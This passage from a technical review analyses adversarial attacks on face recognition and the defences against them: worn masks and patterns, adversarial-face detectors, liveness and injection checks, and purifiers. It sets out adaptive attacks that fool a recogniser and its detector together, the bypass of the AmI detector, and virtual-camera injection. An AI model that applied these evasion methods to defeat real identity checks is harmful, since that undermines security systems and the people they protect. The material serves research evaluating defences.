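The person in front of the camera has to wear the perturbation. The 2023 survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* describes three ways to wear it on the face: eyeglass frames, patches shaped to fit the face, and masks. The choice among them matters more as the person gets farther from the camera.

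At 4.2 metres in SCface, a face measures about 22×29 pixels. If the face is 15 centimetres wide, each pixel covers about 7 millimetres, and the camera can't record a pattern that repeats more often than every 14 millimetres. The rim of a pair of glasses may be only one pixel wide, and the camera will mix its colours with the skin next to it. A mask over the lower half of the face covers about 300 pixels, and would cover about 75 at twice the distance. A pattern designed for a sharp close-up could therefore turn into a uniform colour, just as averaging cancels a fine perturbation when software shrinks an image.

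This favours large areas and coarse patterns, and some experiments suggest that using them makes an attack little less effective. *FACESEC* (2021) found that masks with a grid-based pattern were noticeably more effective than eyeglass frames or stickers whose pixels the attacker could set individually. The masks evaded recognition in 26% to 30% of cases when the attacker knew least about the system and in 99% to 100% when the attacker knew most. *Adversarial Camouflage* restricts its patterns even further, to a few settings for colour, shape and angle, which also makes them easy to reproduce by hand. In simulations, the patterns significantly impaired every recent network tested. Trials on real people were promising, but the results varied between networks.

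*Adversarial Mask* (2021) comes closest to a surveillance test. The researchers printed a pattern on paper and on fabric, and filmed each participant walking along a corridor with a network camera. They computed the pattern on the same ArcFace network that they attacked, so the attacker had full knowledge of the target. Each participant walked once without a mask, twice with the printed pattern, and once each with a plain blue mask, a random pattern, a printed male face and a printed female face. Comparing these walks separates the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering half the face. The physical test in the forehead-patch trial by Kaznacheev and colleagues did not allow such a separation.

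An experiment in which the wearer walks towards a camera tests the effect of distance only if the researchers separate the frames by face size. The average success over a whole walk combines faces that are 20 pixels wide with faces that are 100 pixels wide. Distant frames can also inflate the success rate for evasion, because a recogniser misses many small faces even when they carry no pattern. They don't inflate the rate for impersonation, because the wearer has to match one particular person with whatever remains of the pattern.

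### What nobody seems to have tested yet

By mid-2026, the study by Massoli and colleagues had 12 citations in Scopus, according to its repository record. No later work seems to have repeated the experiment with ArcFace or a newer network, although a small study could easily have been missed. The two networks attacked in the study share a design that is several years old, and recognisers have since become much better at matching small faces. There also seems to be no published comparison of worn adversarial patterns at several measured distances.

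The most useful repeat of the 2020 experiment would let the attacker change only the 768 values of the small capture, which the system would then enlarge. It would need people who were not in the network's training data and a threshold set for a known rate of false matches. Running the same attacks on the enlarged image as well would show how much of the 2020 result came from the extra pixels. The experiment requires no new equipment, because an attack can follow the gradient through the resizing step, as Fort's test on small pictures did.

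## Detecting adversarial faces

An operator can leave the recognition network unchanged and add a detector, a second program that checks each image for signs of tampering. The detector scores each image, and the system rejects or flags any whose score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more ordinary faces.

Researchers plot this trade-off as an ROC curve, which shows the share of attacks caught against the share of unaltered images flagged. They usually report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the detector scores a random adversarial image higher than a random unaltered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

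### Watching the network's inner layers

A perturbation that is almost invisible in the picture has to cause a large change in the embedding. In their 2021 detection study, Massoli and colleagues looked for that change in the layers between the two. They used SE-ResNet-50, which processes a face in 16 blocks of layers, and the same 500 people as in their feature attacks.

The researchers first computed a representative of each person at each block of the network, either the average of that person's photographs or the most central one, called the medoid. For a new image, the program condenses each block's output into one vector and measures its distance from each of that block's 500 representatives. The 16 blocks give 8,000 distances, which describe the image's path through the network. An ordinary photograph of a man should get steadily closer to his own representatives. An adversarial one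 might start on the same path and move towards somebody else's representatives in the later blocks.

A small network then classifies the 8,000 numbers as natural or adversarial. The researchers tried a plain network with 100 hidden units and an LSTM, a type of network designed for sequences. The LSTM did best on average, with medoids and cosine distance. It had these AUCs on attacks of the kinds it had trained on:

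| Attack | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.986 | 0.929 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.991 | 0.930 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.904 | 0.599 |
| Average | 0.960 | 0.819 |

The paper's conclusion gives a best result of 99%, which is for targeted MI-FGSM alone. The results for BIM and MI-FGSM may also overstate the detector's performance. Massoli and colleagues ran those attacks with caps on pixel changes from about 8 to 77 on the 0 to 255 scale, and changes of 77 can be obvious. They don't report results separately for each cap, so we can't tell how well the detector catches the subtle versions.

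A harder test used feature attacks, which were not in the detectors' training data. The next table shows the AUCs with a cap of 10.

| Detector | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network, Euclidean distance | 0.980 | 0.467 |
| LSTM, cosine distance | 0.978 | 0.573 |
| LSTM, Euclidean distance | 0.972 | 0.700 |
| Plain network, cosine distance | 0.915 | 0.609 |

Massoli and colleagues take the targeted results as a sign that different attacks leave similar traces in the inner layers, which seems right for targeted attacks. On untargeted attacks, however, the detector that scored highest on targeted ones did worse than guessing, and even the best detector ranked three in ten pairs of images in the wrong order.

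#### Why the smallest moves are the hardest to catch

An untargeted attack usually stops at the nearest wrong person, which may move the embedding only slightly and leave nearly all of the 8,000 distances about the same. A targeted attack usually has to move the embedding much further, which changes many of the distances. Massoli and colleagues suggest this explanation. The Carlini-Wagner attack also keeps shrinking its perturbation until it is only just large enough to change the label, which probably explains why its untargeted version was so hard to detect.

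Other kinds of detectors also struggle with small perturbations. *USAD* (2026) describes a statistical detector that scored 0.20 against BIM at the smallest of eight perturbation sizes, 0.63 at the second smallest and 0.96 at the third.

These small moves can still help an attacker. In the verification test described earlier, the untargeted feature attack usually got two people accepted as the same person. An attacker willing to pass as whichever enrolled person he most resembles can therefore use this attack, which often works and which this detector detects poorly.

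Deb and colleagues, who built FaceGuard, found that a recognition network's intermediate features mostly represent identity and contain little information about whether a face is adversarial. This may be compatible with Massoli's finding, because Massoli's detector doesn't need a separate sign of tampering if the early and late layers indicate different people. The detector does need representatives to compare with, and everyone in its test images had them. For a gallery of a million people, the same method would produce 16 million numbers per probe. An operator could instead keep a fixed set of 500 reference people, but the study doesn't show how well that would work for people outside the set.

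### Looking for traces in the picture

Other detectors examine only the image, so they work with any recognition network. One approach is to train a classifier on real and adversarial faces, but it may recognise only the attacks it was trained on. Wang, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations*, trained such a classifier on FGSM images. It caught 99.9% of PGD images but only 49.2% of images from TIM, an attack designed to transfer between networks. It caught none from Adv-Makeup, which uses a generative network.

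Their own detector trains on no attacks at all. The program adds artificial noise to half of the real faces, and the detector learns to separate them from the other half. The noise comes in three patterns:

- In the point-wise pattern, each pixel changes at random by up to 5 on the 0 to 255 scale.
- In the block-wise pattern, neighbouring pixels change together.
- In the third pattern, small patches of colour that fade gradually cover parts of the eyes, nose and mouth. They imitate generative attacks, which tend to change the areas that recognisers rely on most.

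The researchers also trained a simple detector on each pattern alone. The table gives AUCs on CelebA-HQ in per cent. AMT-GAN is another generative attack.

| Attack | Point-wise noise only | Block-wise noise only | Colour patches only | All three, complete detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.6 | 81.4 | 65.5 | 99.7 |
| TIM | 64.5 | 98.9 | 70.7 | 96.2 |
| TIP-IM | 68.6 | 81.7 | 68.0 | 91.7 |
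| Adv-Makeup | 50.8 | 76.5 | 85.5 | 96.6 |
| AMT-GAN | 50.1 | 62.3 | 78.0 | 89.7 |

The complete detector also divides the picture into a 7×7 grid, scores each of the 49 regions, and uses the highest score for the whole image. An average would hide a small trace. If one region scored 0.9 and the other 48 scored 0.1, the average would be only 0.12. In the tests, using the maximum raised the AUC on AMT-GAN from 81.9% to 88.4%. The drawback is that a high score in any one region is enough to flag an ordinary face. If each region had a false alarm rate of 0.1% and the regions were independent, the detector would wrongly flag about 4.8% of ordinary faces.

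A final addition makes the detector stricter about what counts as a real face. During training, the program generates feature vectors at the unlikely edges of the distribution of real faces, and the detector learns to reject them. This raised the detector's score by about 1.5 percentage points on both generative attacks.

On Labeled Faces in the Wild, the detector scored at least 99.7% against all eight gradient attacks, and on CelebA-HQ it scored between 91.7% and 99.7%. But most of the faces it caught were probably harmless. The researchers capped the attacks at 5, and their appendix shows that at this cap each of the seven attacks they measured fooled ArcFace less than 2% of the time. At a cap of 10, FGSM still almost never worked, but the other six succeeded on 23% to 87% of faces.

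Stronger perturbations should be easier to detect. A simple detector trained on FGSM images with a perturbation cap of 5 caught every FGSM image with a cap of 10 or 15, but only 54.3% at a cap of 3 and 9.2% at a cap of 2. Wang and colleagues consider such small caps unimportant because the attacks fail so often. But they measured success with a crude version of the attacks, in which one step could use up the whole cap of 5. Massoli's feature attack, also capped at 5, got most impostor pairs past a lenient threshold on a different network. A careful attack may therefore work with changes this detector would miss.

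The researchers also report that a detector trained on Labeled Faces in the Wild failed to detect adversarial faces made from CelebA-HQ, even though both are collections of celebrity photographs that they had aligned and resized in the same way. An operator would probably have to train the detector on images from the system's own cameras and retrain it when the cameras change.

The same group's next detector is trained on noise modeled on one real attack. In *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) collect the perturbations that FGSM adds to 1,000 images and fit a normal distribution to them. During training, they repeatedly shift that distribution slightly and draw new noise from it, so the detector is trained on many variations of FGSM's noise. A mask then restricts the noise to detailed parts of the picture.

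This detector had an AUC of 0.989 on TIP-IM, 0.976 on Adv-Makeup and 0.922 on AMT-GAN. It scored 0.9999 on adversarial stickers, glasses and masks. A score that high needs a control, but the main results include no comparison with plain stickers or masks in the same places, so the detector may have learned to flag anything that covers part of the face.

### Faces altered by diffusion models

Diffusion attacks such as DiffAttack redraw the face instead of adding noise, so a detector trained on noise may miss them. The 2024 detector had an AUC of 0.922 on each of two diffusion attacks, but the tests used only general photographs from ImageNet. One of the two attacks is called Diff-Attack, an earlier method than Ahmadieh and Karimian's DiffAttack.

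EPSAD, a detector that also uses a diffusion model, had an AUC above 0.99 on every gradient attack in the same study, but only 0.470 and 0.151 on the two diffusion attacks. The last score is far worse than guessing, which means EPSAD usually rated the altered pictures as more natural than the real ones. This suggests that a detector's results on PGD or BIM poorly predict its results on diffusion attacks. The 2024 detector depended heavily on its mask, which confines the noise to edges. When Wang and colleagues removed the mask, the detector's AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.56.

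Detectors of AI-made faces might also catch adversarial ones. *Scalable Face Security Vision Foundation Model for Deepfake, Diffusion, and Spoofing Detection* (2025) trained a detector on a single early face-swapping method and tested it on faces from 13 diffusion models, where the detector clearly outperformed other large vision models. But those faces were forgeries meant to fool people, and a detector that works on them may not work on adversarial faces. In the 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, two forgery detectors had AUCs of only 52.5% and 61.8% on Adv-Makeup.

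A forgery detector may catch DiffAttack more easily than Adv-Makeup, because Stable Diffusion's decoder generates DiffAttack's whole picture and could leave traces everywhere, including in the background. If so, the detector would also flag photographs that someone had retouched with the same software for harmless reasons. Ahmadieh and Karimian's faces would make a good test set, because they keep much of a real photograph and have a measured success rate against recognisers.

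An attacker can also perturb a diffusion-made face so that detectors miss it. Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, did this to 1,002 faces for a competition, changing each colour value by at most 2. In their own tests, at least 95% of the faces evaded 15 of the 17 detectors. In the competition, the evasion rate was 90% against the organisers' detectors and 57.6% against other participants' detectors, which were presumably less familiar to them.

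The same researchers then tried to detect such perturbations by running each image through a deepfake detector twice, once unfiltered and once after a small median filter, and measuring how much the output changed. The filter disturbs fine noise, so adversarial images tend to produce a larger change. With the best of six detectors, the AUC was between 0.81 and 0.98 for four sources of adversarial images. The method broke down when the images had been saved as JPEG files at a quality of 70, which seriously limits its use on photographs from the web.

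### When the attacker plans for the detector

Nearly all these results have the same weakness. The attacker computed each image to fool the recogniser, with no regard for the detector. An adaptive attack takes both into account. If *g* is the recognition network, *t* the target's template and *D* the detector's score, the attacker can look for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon}\; \cos\big(g(x + \delta),\, t\big) - \lambda\, D(x + \delta)$$

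The first term makes the face match the target, and the second keeps the detector from flagging it. If the weight λ is too small, the detector flags the image, and if it is too large, the face no longer matches. Most detectors are neural networks, so the attacker can compute gradients through them as well.

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods. A detector built for faces fared no better two years later.

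#### The case of AmI

AmI ("Attacks Meet Interpretability") is a 2018 detector for the VGG-Face classifier. According to *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025), it is based on the premise that a correct prediction should depend on features people can understand, such as the eyes or nose. To find the neurons that respond to noses, AmI swaps the nose in a photograph and records which neurons change. It then puts the original nose into other photographs and records which neurons stay the same. The neurons on both lists are called witnesses.

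AmI makes a copy of the network in which the witness neurons are strengthened and the others weakened. If the original and the copy identify different people, AmI flags the image. Its developers claimed that it caught at least 90% of Carlini-Wagner attacks.

Carlini (2019) showed in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* that the detector is not robust. He picked a wrong person at random, made an image that the original network confidently identified as that person, and checked whether AmI's copy of the network agreed. If it didn't, he tried again. He used the copy only for this check and did not design the attack around the detector. He succeeded with every photograph, in a median of 25 tries. AmI caught none of the resulting images, although it flagged 9.9% of ordinary ones.

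Carlini's result is compatible with the developers' claim. If every try had the same chance of success, a median of 25 tries would mean a chance of about 2.7%, so AmI would have flagged about 97% of them. The 90% detection rate describes a typical attack image. An attacker who can run the detector in private submits only the images that work, so only the 0% rate is relevant to him. Carlini had to accept whichever wrong name came up, so the attack would hide a person's identity but wouldn't let them impersonate someone in particular.

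Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) defended the idea behind AmI in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*. They generated 6,705 images with Carlini's code and confirmed his result at AmI's default settings. They then lowered β, which controls how much AmI strengthens the witnesses, from its default of 60 to 5. For a neuron whose value is two standard deviations above the minimum, this raises the multiplier from about 1.18 to about 1.48. With β at 5, AmI flagged every image that had passed before.

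This reply doesn't show that the detector is robust, because the images had been selected to pass the old version and the researchers report no new attempt to fool the retuned one. They also give no false alarm rate for it, though stronger witnesses would probably make the two networks disagree more often about ordinary faces too.

They also found that they could reproduce the developers' published detection rates only by choosing a different β for most of the attacks, from 8 for patches to 19 for one type of glasses. With the default β, AmI caught 19% of one set of patch attacks instead of the published 97%. This is more damaging to AmI than their other finding, because an operator doesn't know which attack is coming and so can't choose β to suit it.

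#### Detectors that may hold up better

Wang and colleagues tested their 2024 detector with an attack on the classifier and the detector together. The AUC was between 0.902 and 0.918, compared with more than 0.99 for ordinary attacks on the same pictures. That is a much smaller drop than AmI's, but the test was weak. It used a single balance between fooling the classifier and fooling the detector, whereas a determined attacker would try several for each image. An attacker needs an image that fools both networks, but Wang and colleagues don't report how many did. The test also used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles, so we don't know how the detector would do on faces.

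*Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) tested three detectors of AI-made images that compare a picture with a diffusion model's reconstruction of it. A 100-step PGD attack with a cap of 8 reduced their accuracy to nearly zero on images from all four generators. *Robustness in AI-Generated Detection* (2025) found that detectors of AI-made faces were also easy to fool, but that training them on attacked images helped, as did the reconstruction method. The improvement held when the test images resembled the training images. The detectors in *Fragile Reconstruction* had been trained only on unattacked images, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to.

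Neither Massoli's inner-layer detector nor the 2023 detector by Wang and colleagues was tested against an adaptive attack in its own paper. An attacker could try to fool Massoli's detector by pulling the outputs of all 16 blocks towards those of a genuine photograph of the target, so that the whole path looked natural. This might be difficult with a small perturbation, since the outputs of the early layers closely follow the visible picture, but only an experiment would show whether it is.

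An operator can keep the detector secret, so few attackers may have a copy, and an attacker who probes it through a login page risks an alarm with every attempt. This is a reasonable defence against someone who downloads an attack program and submits the result, but a weaker one against someone who uses the published recipes to train a substitute detector and relies on the attack transferring to the real one. The AmI detector also failed against an attack that used none of its gradients. An adaptive attack must still fool the recogniser and evade the detector within the same perturbation budget, so a detector may force the attacker to accept a poorer match or a more visible change.

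### Why most alarms would be false

Even if no attacker adapts to the detector, most of its alarms can be false because attacks are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of adversarial faces and flags 1% of ordinary ones, and that one probe in 10,000 is an attack. In a million probes, it catches 95 of the 100 attacks and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary faces. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are real.

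In general, if π is the share of probes that are attacks, *t* the share of attacks caught and *f* the false alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1 - \pi) f}$$

Even if the detector caught every attack (*t* = 100%), the share of alarms that are real would rise only to 0.99%. Reducing false alarms helps much more, but for half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one ordinary face in 10,500. AmI flags 9.9% of ordinary faces, so with the 90% detection its developers claimed, about one alarm in 1,100 would be real.

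An operator can't tell from an AUC whether a detector can meet such a standard. The AUC averages over all false alarm rates, including ones no operator would accept, so two detectors with an AUC of 0.96 can catch very different shares of attacks at a false alarm rate of 0.01%. Evaluators of face recognition fix the false match rate and report the misses. Papers on detectors would be more useful if they fixed the false alarm rate and reported the share of attacks missed.

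The mix of genuine and attack samples in test sets also hides the problem. Wang and colleagues used equal numbers of real and adversarial faces. *Benchmarking Unified Face Attack Detection via Hierarchical Prompt Tuning* (2025) introduced a collection of 697,347 videos that covers 54 types of attack. Only 18,250 of the videos are genuine, so a program that labeled every video an attack would be right 97.4% of the time.

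How much the false alarms matter depends on how the system responds to an alarm. At a border gate, staff would have to check 9,999 ordinary travellers manually to catch 95 attackers. On a phone, the user just takes another picture. If the second picture gave an independent result, only about 100 ordinary users in a million would trigger the alarm twice, along with about 90 of the 100 attackers. Nearly half of the double alarms would then be real.

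The results of repeated attempts wouldn't be independent, because a face that sets off the detector due to poor light or a cheap camera will probably set it off again. Retries also help the attacker. If each new image had an independent 5% chance of getting past the detector, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 attempts, so the system would have to limit retries.

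The rate of one attack in 10,000 probes is an assumption, and some services may attract many more attacks. If one probe in 100 were an attack, 49% of the alarms would be real. An operator needs to estimate what share of probes are attacks before deciding whether a detector is worth having.

### Small faces

Massoli's group studied detection and low resolution in separate papers. In the detection paper, they resized every photograph so that its shortest side measured 256 pixels, and they did not report results by original size. Their study of attacks on small probe images does not include a detector. The 2023 detector by Wang and colleagues also worked on faces resized to 256×256 pixels, most of them from good photographs.

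Before the group retrained its network on mixed sizes, the embedding of a 16-pixel face usually landed far from those of the same person's large photographs. A detector that measures distances from representatives made from ordinary photographs might therefore flag such a face even if nobody had altered it. It might also miss more real attacks, since an untargeted attack on blurred faces can succeed by moving the embedding a shorter distance. The retrained network puts small faces closer to large ones, which could reduce the false alarms.

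How well a detector that examines the picture works may depend on whether the attacker adds the perturbation before or after the face is enlarged. Added afterward, the perturbation is fine noise over a smooth, blurred face and should be easy to find. If the attacker adds it to a 16-pixel capture, enlarging the face to 256 pixels spreads each change over a block about 16 pixels wide. The enlarged perturbation no longer resembles the point-wise pattern, though it might resemble the block-wise one. Surveillance images also contain sensor noise and compression damage, which could hide a perturbation or look like one.

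Detection can work on small pictures. Wang and colleagues' 2023 method had AUCs of 94.4% to 99.8% on the 32×32-pixel pictures of CIFAR-10, though it had apparently been trained on pictures of the same kind. A detector trained on one set of good face photographs failed on another, so using it on footage from a distant surveillance camera without retraining seems unlikely to work.

To test this, a researcher could set a separate threshold for each face size, so that the detector flags 1% of unaltered faces at that size, and then attack the small capture and the enlarged image separately. With a single threshold for all sizes, the detector might seem to catch many attacks on small faces when it was flagging every small face, altered or not.

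### Checking how the image arrived

Some checks can stop an adversarial face without finding the perturbation. Presentation attack detection, also called anti-spoofing or a liveness check, tests whether a live face is in front of the camera or a photograph, screen or mask. According to *Virtual camera detection* (2025), this check usually runs before recognition. Injection attack detection tests whether the video came from a real camera.

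In a simple injection attack, the attacker installs a virtual camera, a program that the computer treats as a camera but that plays any video he chooses. He can play a recording of the victim, or film himself while software replaces his face with the victim's in real time. The same program could add a perturbation to each frame.

*Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2024) explains why video injection is hard to prevent. Operating systems can't verify that a video source is a real camera, so someone who controls the device can register a fake one. Encrypting the connection doesn't help, because the false video enters before encryption. Virtual cameras are easiest to use on a PC, but attackers can also inject video into phones through modified hardware or software.

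The next table sets out which check could stop which adversarial face, judging by what each check examines.

| Route of the adversarial face | Liveness check | Injection check |
|---|---|---|
| Altered file uploaded to a service | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Altered video from a virtual camera | May pass, since the video can show a live person | Could stop it |
| Altered photograph held up to the camera | Should stop it | Passes |
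| Pattern worn by a live person | May pass | Passes |
| Altered photograph already in the gallery | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Unlike the detectors described above, an injection check that examines the device and not the face can't be fooled by changing the pixels. The attacker has to deceive it about the hardware instead, which takes different skills. A liveness check, by contrast, is often a neural network that examines the picture, so an adaptive attack can include it as another term in the objective.

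Worn patterns are the hardest case for both checks, because a real camera is filming a live person. A liveness check might detect paper or an unusual mask, but it might also reject people wearing ordinary glasses or medical masks. Some newer systems use one detector trained for both physical and digital attacks. *UniShield* (2026), for example, distinguishes real faces from printed photographs, replayed videos, adversarial faces and three kinds of deepfake.

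Neither check covers the enrolment image if the system accepts it as a file. The dating-app experiments described earlier exploited this by putting the false face in the profile picture. A service could extend the checks to enrolment by capturing the image in its own camera session, as a bank might when a customer opens an account. A company that builds its gallery from web photographs can't do that, so it would have to rely on detectors that examine the image.

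## Removing perturbations before recognition

A system can try to remove any perturbation from a suspicious face image instead of rejecting it. This processing, called purification, takes place before the image reaches the recogniser, which needs no retraining. Purification may also remove details of the face, so a purifier needs testing on unaltered faces as much as on altered ones.

### Compression, blurring and resizing

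JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8×8 pixels and stores the finest patterns in each block only roughly. This weakens a perturbation that alternates from pixel to pixel, but a change shared by the whole block survives. Blurring an image, or shrinking it and enlarging it again, has a similar effect. Random resizing also shifts the perturbation, but attackers who use the input diversity method have prepared for that.

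Deb and colleagues tested a JPEG-based purifier called Feature Distillation. Under six evasion attacks, it raised the share of genuine pairs that ArcFace accepted from 34.27% to 41.77%. On unaltered faces, it lowered that share from 99.82% to 94.64%. Using it on every probe would therefore increase the number of genuine users accepted only if more than about 41% of the probes were attacks.

The benefit also depends on the recogniser. Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, attacked celebrity photographs with 10 steps of PGD, which reduced the accuracy of three face networks to almost zero. SHIELD, a JPEG-based defence, restored it to 84.1% for FaceNet but only 17.3% for ArcFace. A heavy Gaussian blur brought it to 51.4% for FaceNet and 2.8% for ArcFace. The researchers don't report accuracy on blurred but unaltered faces, so ArcFace's 2.8% could mean that the perturbation survived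 or that the blur made the faces unrecognisable.

In *Iterative Window Mean Filter* (2024), Wang, Sun and colleagues (a different group from the one whose detectors appear above) compared more methods on InsightFace, a widely used recogniser. They attacked photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild with SGADV, a white-box impersonation attack on the embedding, and let each pixel value change by up to about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. The table gives the error rate at the threshold where the system rejects genuine faces as often as it accepts adversarial ones.

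| Processing | Equal error rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Median filter | 57.40 |
| Mean filter | 33.40 |
| Gaussian noise | 7.60 |
| Iterative window mean filter (IWMF) | 6.36 |
| Diffusion model, no added noise | 82.61 |
| Gaussian noise, then diffusion model | 5.00 |
| IWMF, Gaussian noise, then diffusion model | 3.22 |

An ordinary mean filter replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbourhood. IWMF picks a 3×3 square at random, replaces all its values with their average, and repeats this thousands of times, each time on the output of the previous step. The random order makes the outcome harder for an attacker to predict. Enlarging the squares to 5×5 raised the error rate of the full method in the last row from 3.22% to 20.86%, so the filter works well only within a narrow range of strengths.

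Super-resolution did worse than denoising as the final step. The error rate was 9.40% when the diffusion model doubled the image's resolution and 4.40% when it ran in the same mode without enlarging the image.

### FaceGuard: repairing only what looks altered

FaceGuard, which Deb and colleagues published in 2020, avoids most of the harm to genuine users by purifying only the images that a detector flags. Its three networks train together on CASIA-WebFace, a set of about 494,000 photographs of 10,575 people. The researchers removed 84 people who also appear in the test set.

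The generator makes the attacks. It takes a real face *x* and a list *z* of 128 random numbers, and outputs a perturbation *G*(*x*, *z*). Training rewards it for lowering the cosine similarity between the altered and original faces on FaceNet while keeping the change small and the picture realistic. With those goals alone, it would tend to produce one perturbation per photograph, and the detector might learn to recognise only that one. The researchers therefore also reward a high value of

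$$\frac{\|G(x, z_1) - G(x, z_2)\|_1}{\|z_1 - z_2\|_1}$$

which is large when two random lists give very different perturbations of the same face.

The detector is trained alongside the generator, learning to separate real faces from the generator's latest output. A detector trained afterwards, on the finished generator's output, was right only 52.01% of the time on AdvFaces, the strongest attack in the researchers' tests. Training the two together raised this to 99.84%, probably because the detector was then trained on all the perturbations the generator produced as it learned.

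The purifier *P* estimates the perturbation and subtracts it:

$$x_{pur} = x_{adv} - P(x_{adv})$$

The purifier is trained to produce an image that matches the original on FaceNet, stays close to the original pixels, needs only a small correction and is classified as real by the detector. In use, images that score below 0.5 on the detector go straight to the recogniser, and all others go through the purifier first.

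Deb and colleagues tested the system on six attacks that it had not trained on, using ArcFace instead of FaceNet as the recogniser. The detector wrongly flagged 28 of 9,164 real photographs and missed 46 of 54,984 adversarial ones. Nearly all the missed images were geometric warps. The next table shows the percentage of genuine pairs that ArcFace accepted at a false accept rate of 0.1%.

| Purifier | Unaltered faces | Adversarial faces |
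|---|---|---|
| None | 99.82 | 34.27 |
| MagNet | 94.47 | 38.32 |
| Defense-GAN | 96.78 | 39.21 |
| Feature Distillation (JPEG) | 94.64 | 41.77 |
| A-VAE | 93.71 | 51.99 |
| NRP | 97.54 | 61.44 |
| FaceGuard | 99.81 | 77.46 |

The first column overstates the advantage of FaceGuard's purifier, because the other methods processed every photograph, while FaceGuard's detector let it skip almost all the real ones. The JPEG method would hardly affect genuine users either if an operator put the same detector in front of it. The second column compares the purifiers more fairly, and FaceGuard still leads there by 16 percentage points.

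Even so, more than a fifth of the adversarial faces evaded recognition after purification. The 77.46% is also an average over attacks of very different strength. With no defence, ArcFace accepted about 70% of the faces altered by the two weakest attacks but only 0.17% of those altered by AdvFaces. The paper doesn't break the result down by attack, so readers can't tell how well the purifier worked against the strong ones.

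The design makes false alarms less harmful, because if the detector wrongly flags a traveller's photograph, the system repairs the photograph unnecessarily instead of rejecting the traveller. But any adversarial face that the detector misses reaches the recogniser unrepaired, so an adaptive attacker could concentrate on fooling the detector. Deb and colleagues did not test such an attack, and they tested only evasion, not impersonation.

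They also found that larger perturbations were easier to detect but harder to repair. The purifier's correction resembled the true perturbation most closely when the attack had changed a few local areas. The faint changes across the whole face that are typical of gradient attacks were harder to undo.

### Drowning the perturbation in noise

DiffPure, which the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) calls the canonical diffusion-based defence for images, doesn't try to estimate the perturbation. It adds random noise to the suspicious image *x′* and then runs a diffusion model that has learned to turn noisy pictures into clean ones. The first step is

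$$x_T = \sqrt{\alpha_T}\, x' + \sqrt{1 - \alpha_T}\, \epsilon$$

where *ε* stands for Gaussian noise here, not the perturbation budget. When α is close to 1, most of the image remains, and when it is close to 0, almost nothing but noise does. As the noise increases, the altered and unaltered versions of a photograph become harder to tell apart, so the model tends to reconstruct the same clean picture from both.

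Photographs of two different people also become harder to tell apart. A face recogniser has to distinguish people by small details, and a diffusion model can replace those details with ones from some other plausible face. This matters less for classifying animals, because the label "dog" is still correct if the dog's fur changes slightly.

Wang and colleagues used a noise level of 0.15. If that is on the same 0 to 1 scale as their perturbation limit, the noise typically changes a value by 38 on the 0 to 255 scale, about five times as much as the attack. However, noise hides a change to a single pixel much better than a change to a whole area, because random noise largely cancels when averaged over many pixels.

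| Area that changes together | Perturbation | Typical noise, averaged over the area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 8 | 38 |
| 4×4 pixels | 8 | 9.6 |
| 8×8 pixels | 8 | 4.8 |
| 16×16 pixels | 8 | 2.4 |

A perturbation that covers an 8×8 area is therefore still visible in the noisy image, and the diffusion model may reproduce it as if it were a shadow on the skin. Broad facial features survive for the same reason, which helps explain why this much noise did little harm to recognition. Adding enough noise to hide the coarse perturbation would also hide many of those features.

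The InsightFace results fit this account. DI²-FGSM in the table is the input diversity attack, which Wang and colleagues used in a black-box setting with a limit of 4. All figures are percentages.

| System | Genuine faces rejected | SGADV faces accepted | DI²-FGSM faces accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, threshold 0.6131 | 0.28 | 100.0 | 95.00 |
| DiffPure, threshold 0.6131 | 0.38 | 69.4 | 94.77 |
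| DiffPure, threshold 0.7119 | 5.00 | 5.0 | 41.67 |

At the original threshold, DiffPure rejected hardly any more genuine faces but let most of the attacks through. Wang and colleagues had to raise the threshold to 0.7119 to get the SGADV success rate down to 5%, and the system then rejected one genuine face in 20. They point out that purification had almost no effect on the black-box attack, so nearly all the improvement against it came from the higher threshold. They don't report how the undefended system would have done at that threshold, so it is unclear how much DiffPure contributed against SGADV.

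The much simpler IWMF filter worked better on the black-box attack. At the original threshold, it cut the acceptance rate from 95.00% to 43.33%, and the system rejected 0.78% of genuine faces.

A fixed noise level also suits only a limited range of attacks. With the higher threshold, DiffPure let through 17.4% of faces altered by APGD, a stronger variant of PGD. Halving the perturbation limit lowered that rate to 1.4%, and doubling it raised the rate to 92.8%. An adaptive attack that included DiffPure in its calculations succeeded 99.4% of the time at the normal limit. Beyond face recognition, *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a broad evaluation which found that earlier studies had overestimated the robustness that diffusion models provide.

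#### Faster purifiers

In tests by Wang and colleagues, DiffPure took 3.41 seconds to process a single 112×112 face, or about 0.9 seconds per face in a batch of 500. A person unlocking a phone might tolerate a delay of a few seconds, but a system processing video of a crowd would quickly fall behind.

Huang and colleagues report that DiffPure took about 53 seconds per image on ImageNet photographs, while their own method, DBLP, took 0.2 seconds. DBLP trains a diffusion model to turn a noisy adversarial image into a clean one in very few steps. To keep the model from losing detail, DBLP also extracts outlines from several blurred copies of the photograph and uses them as a guide.

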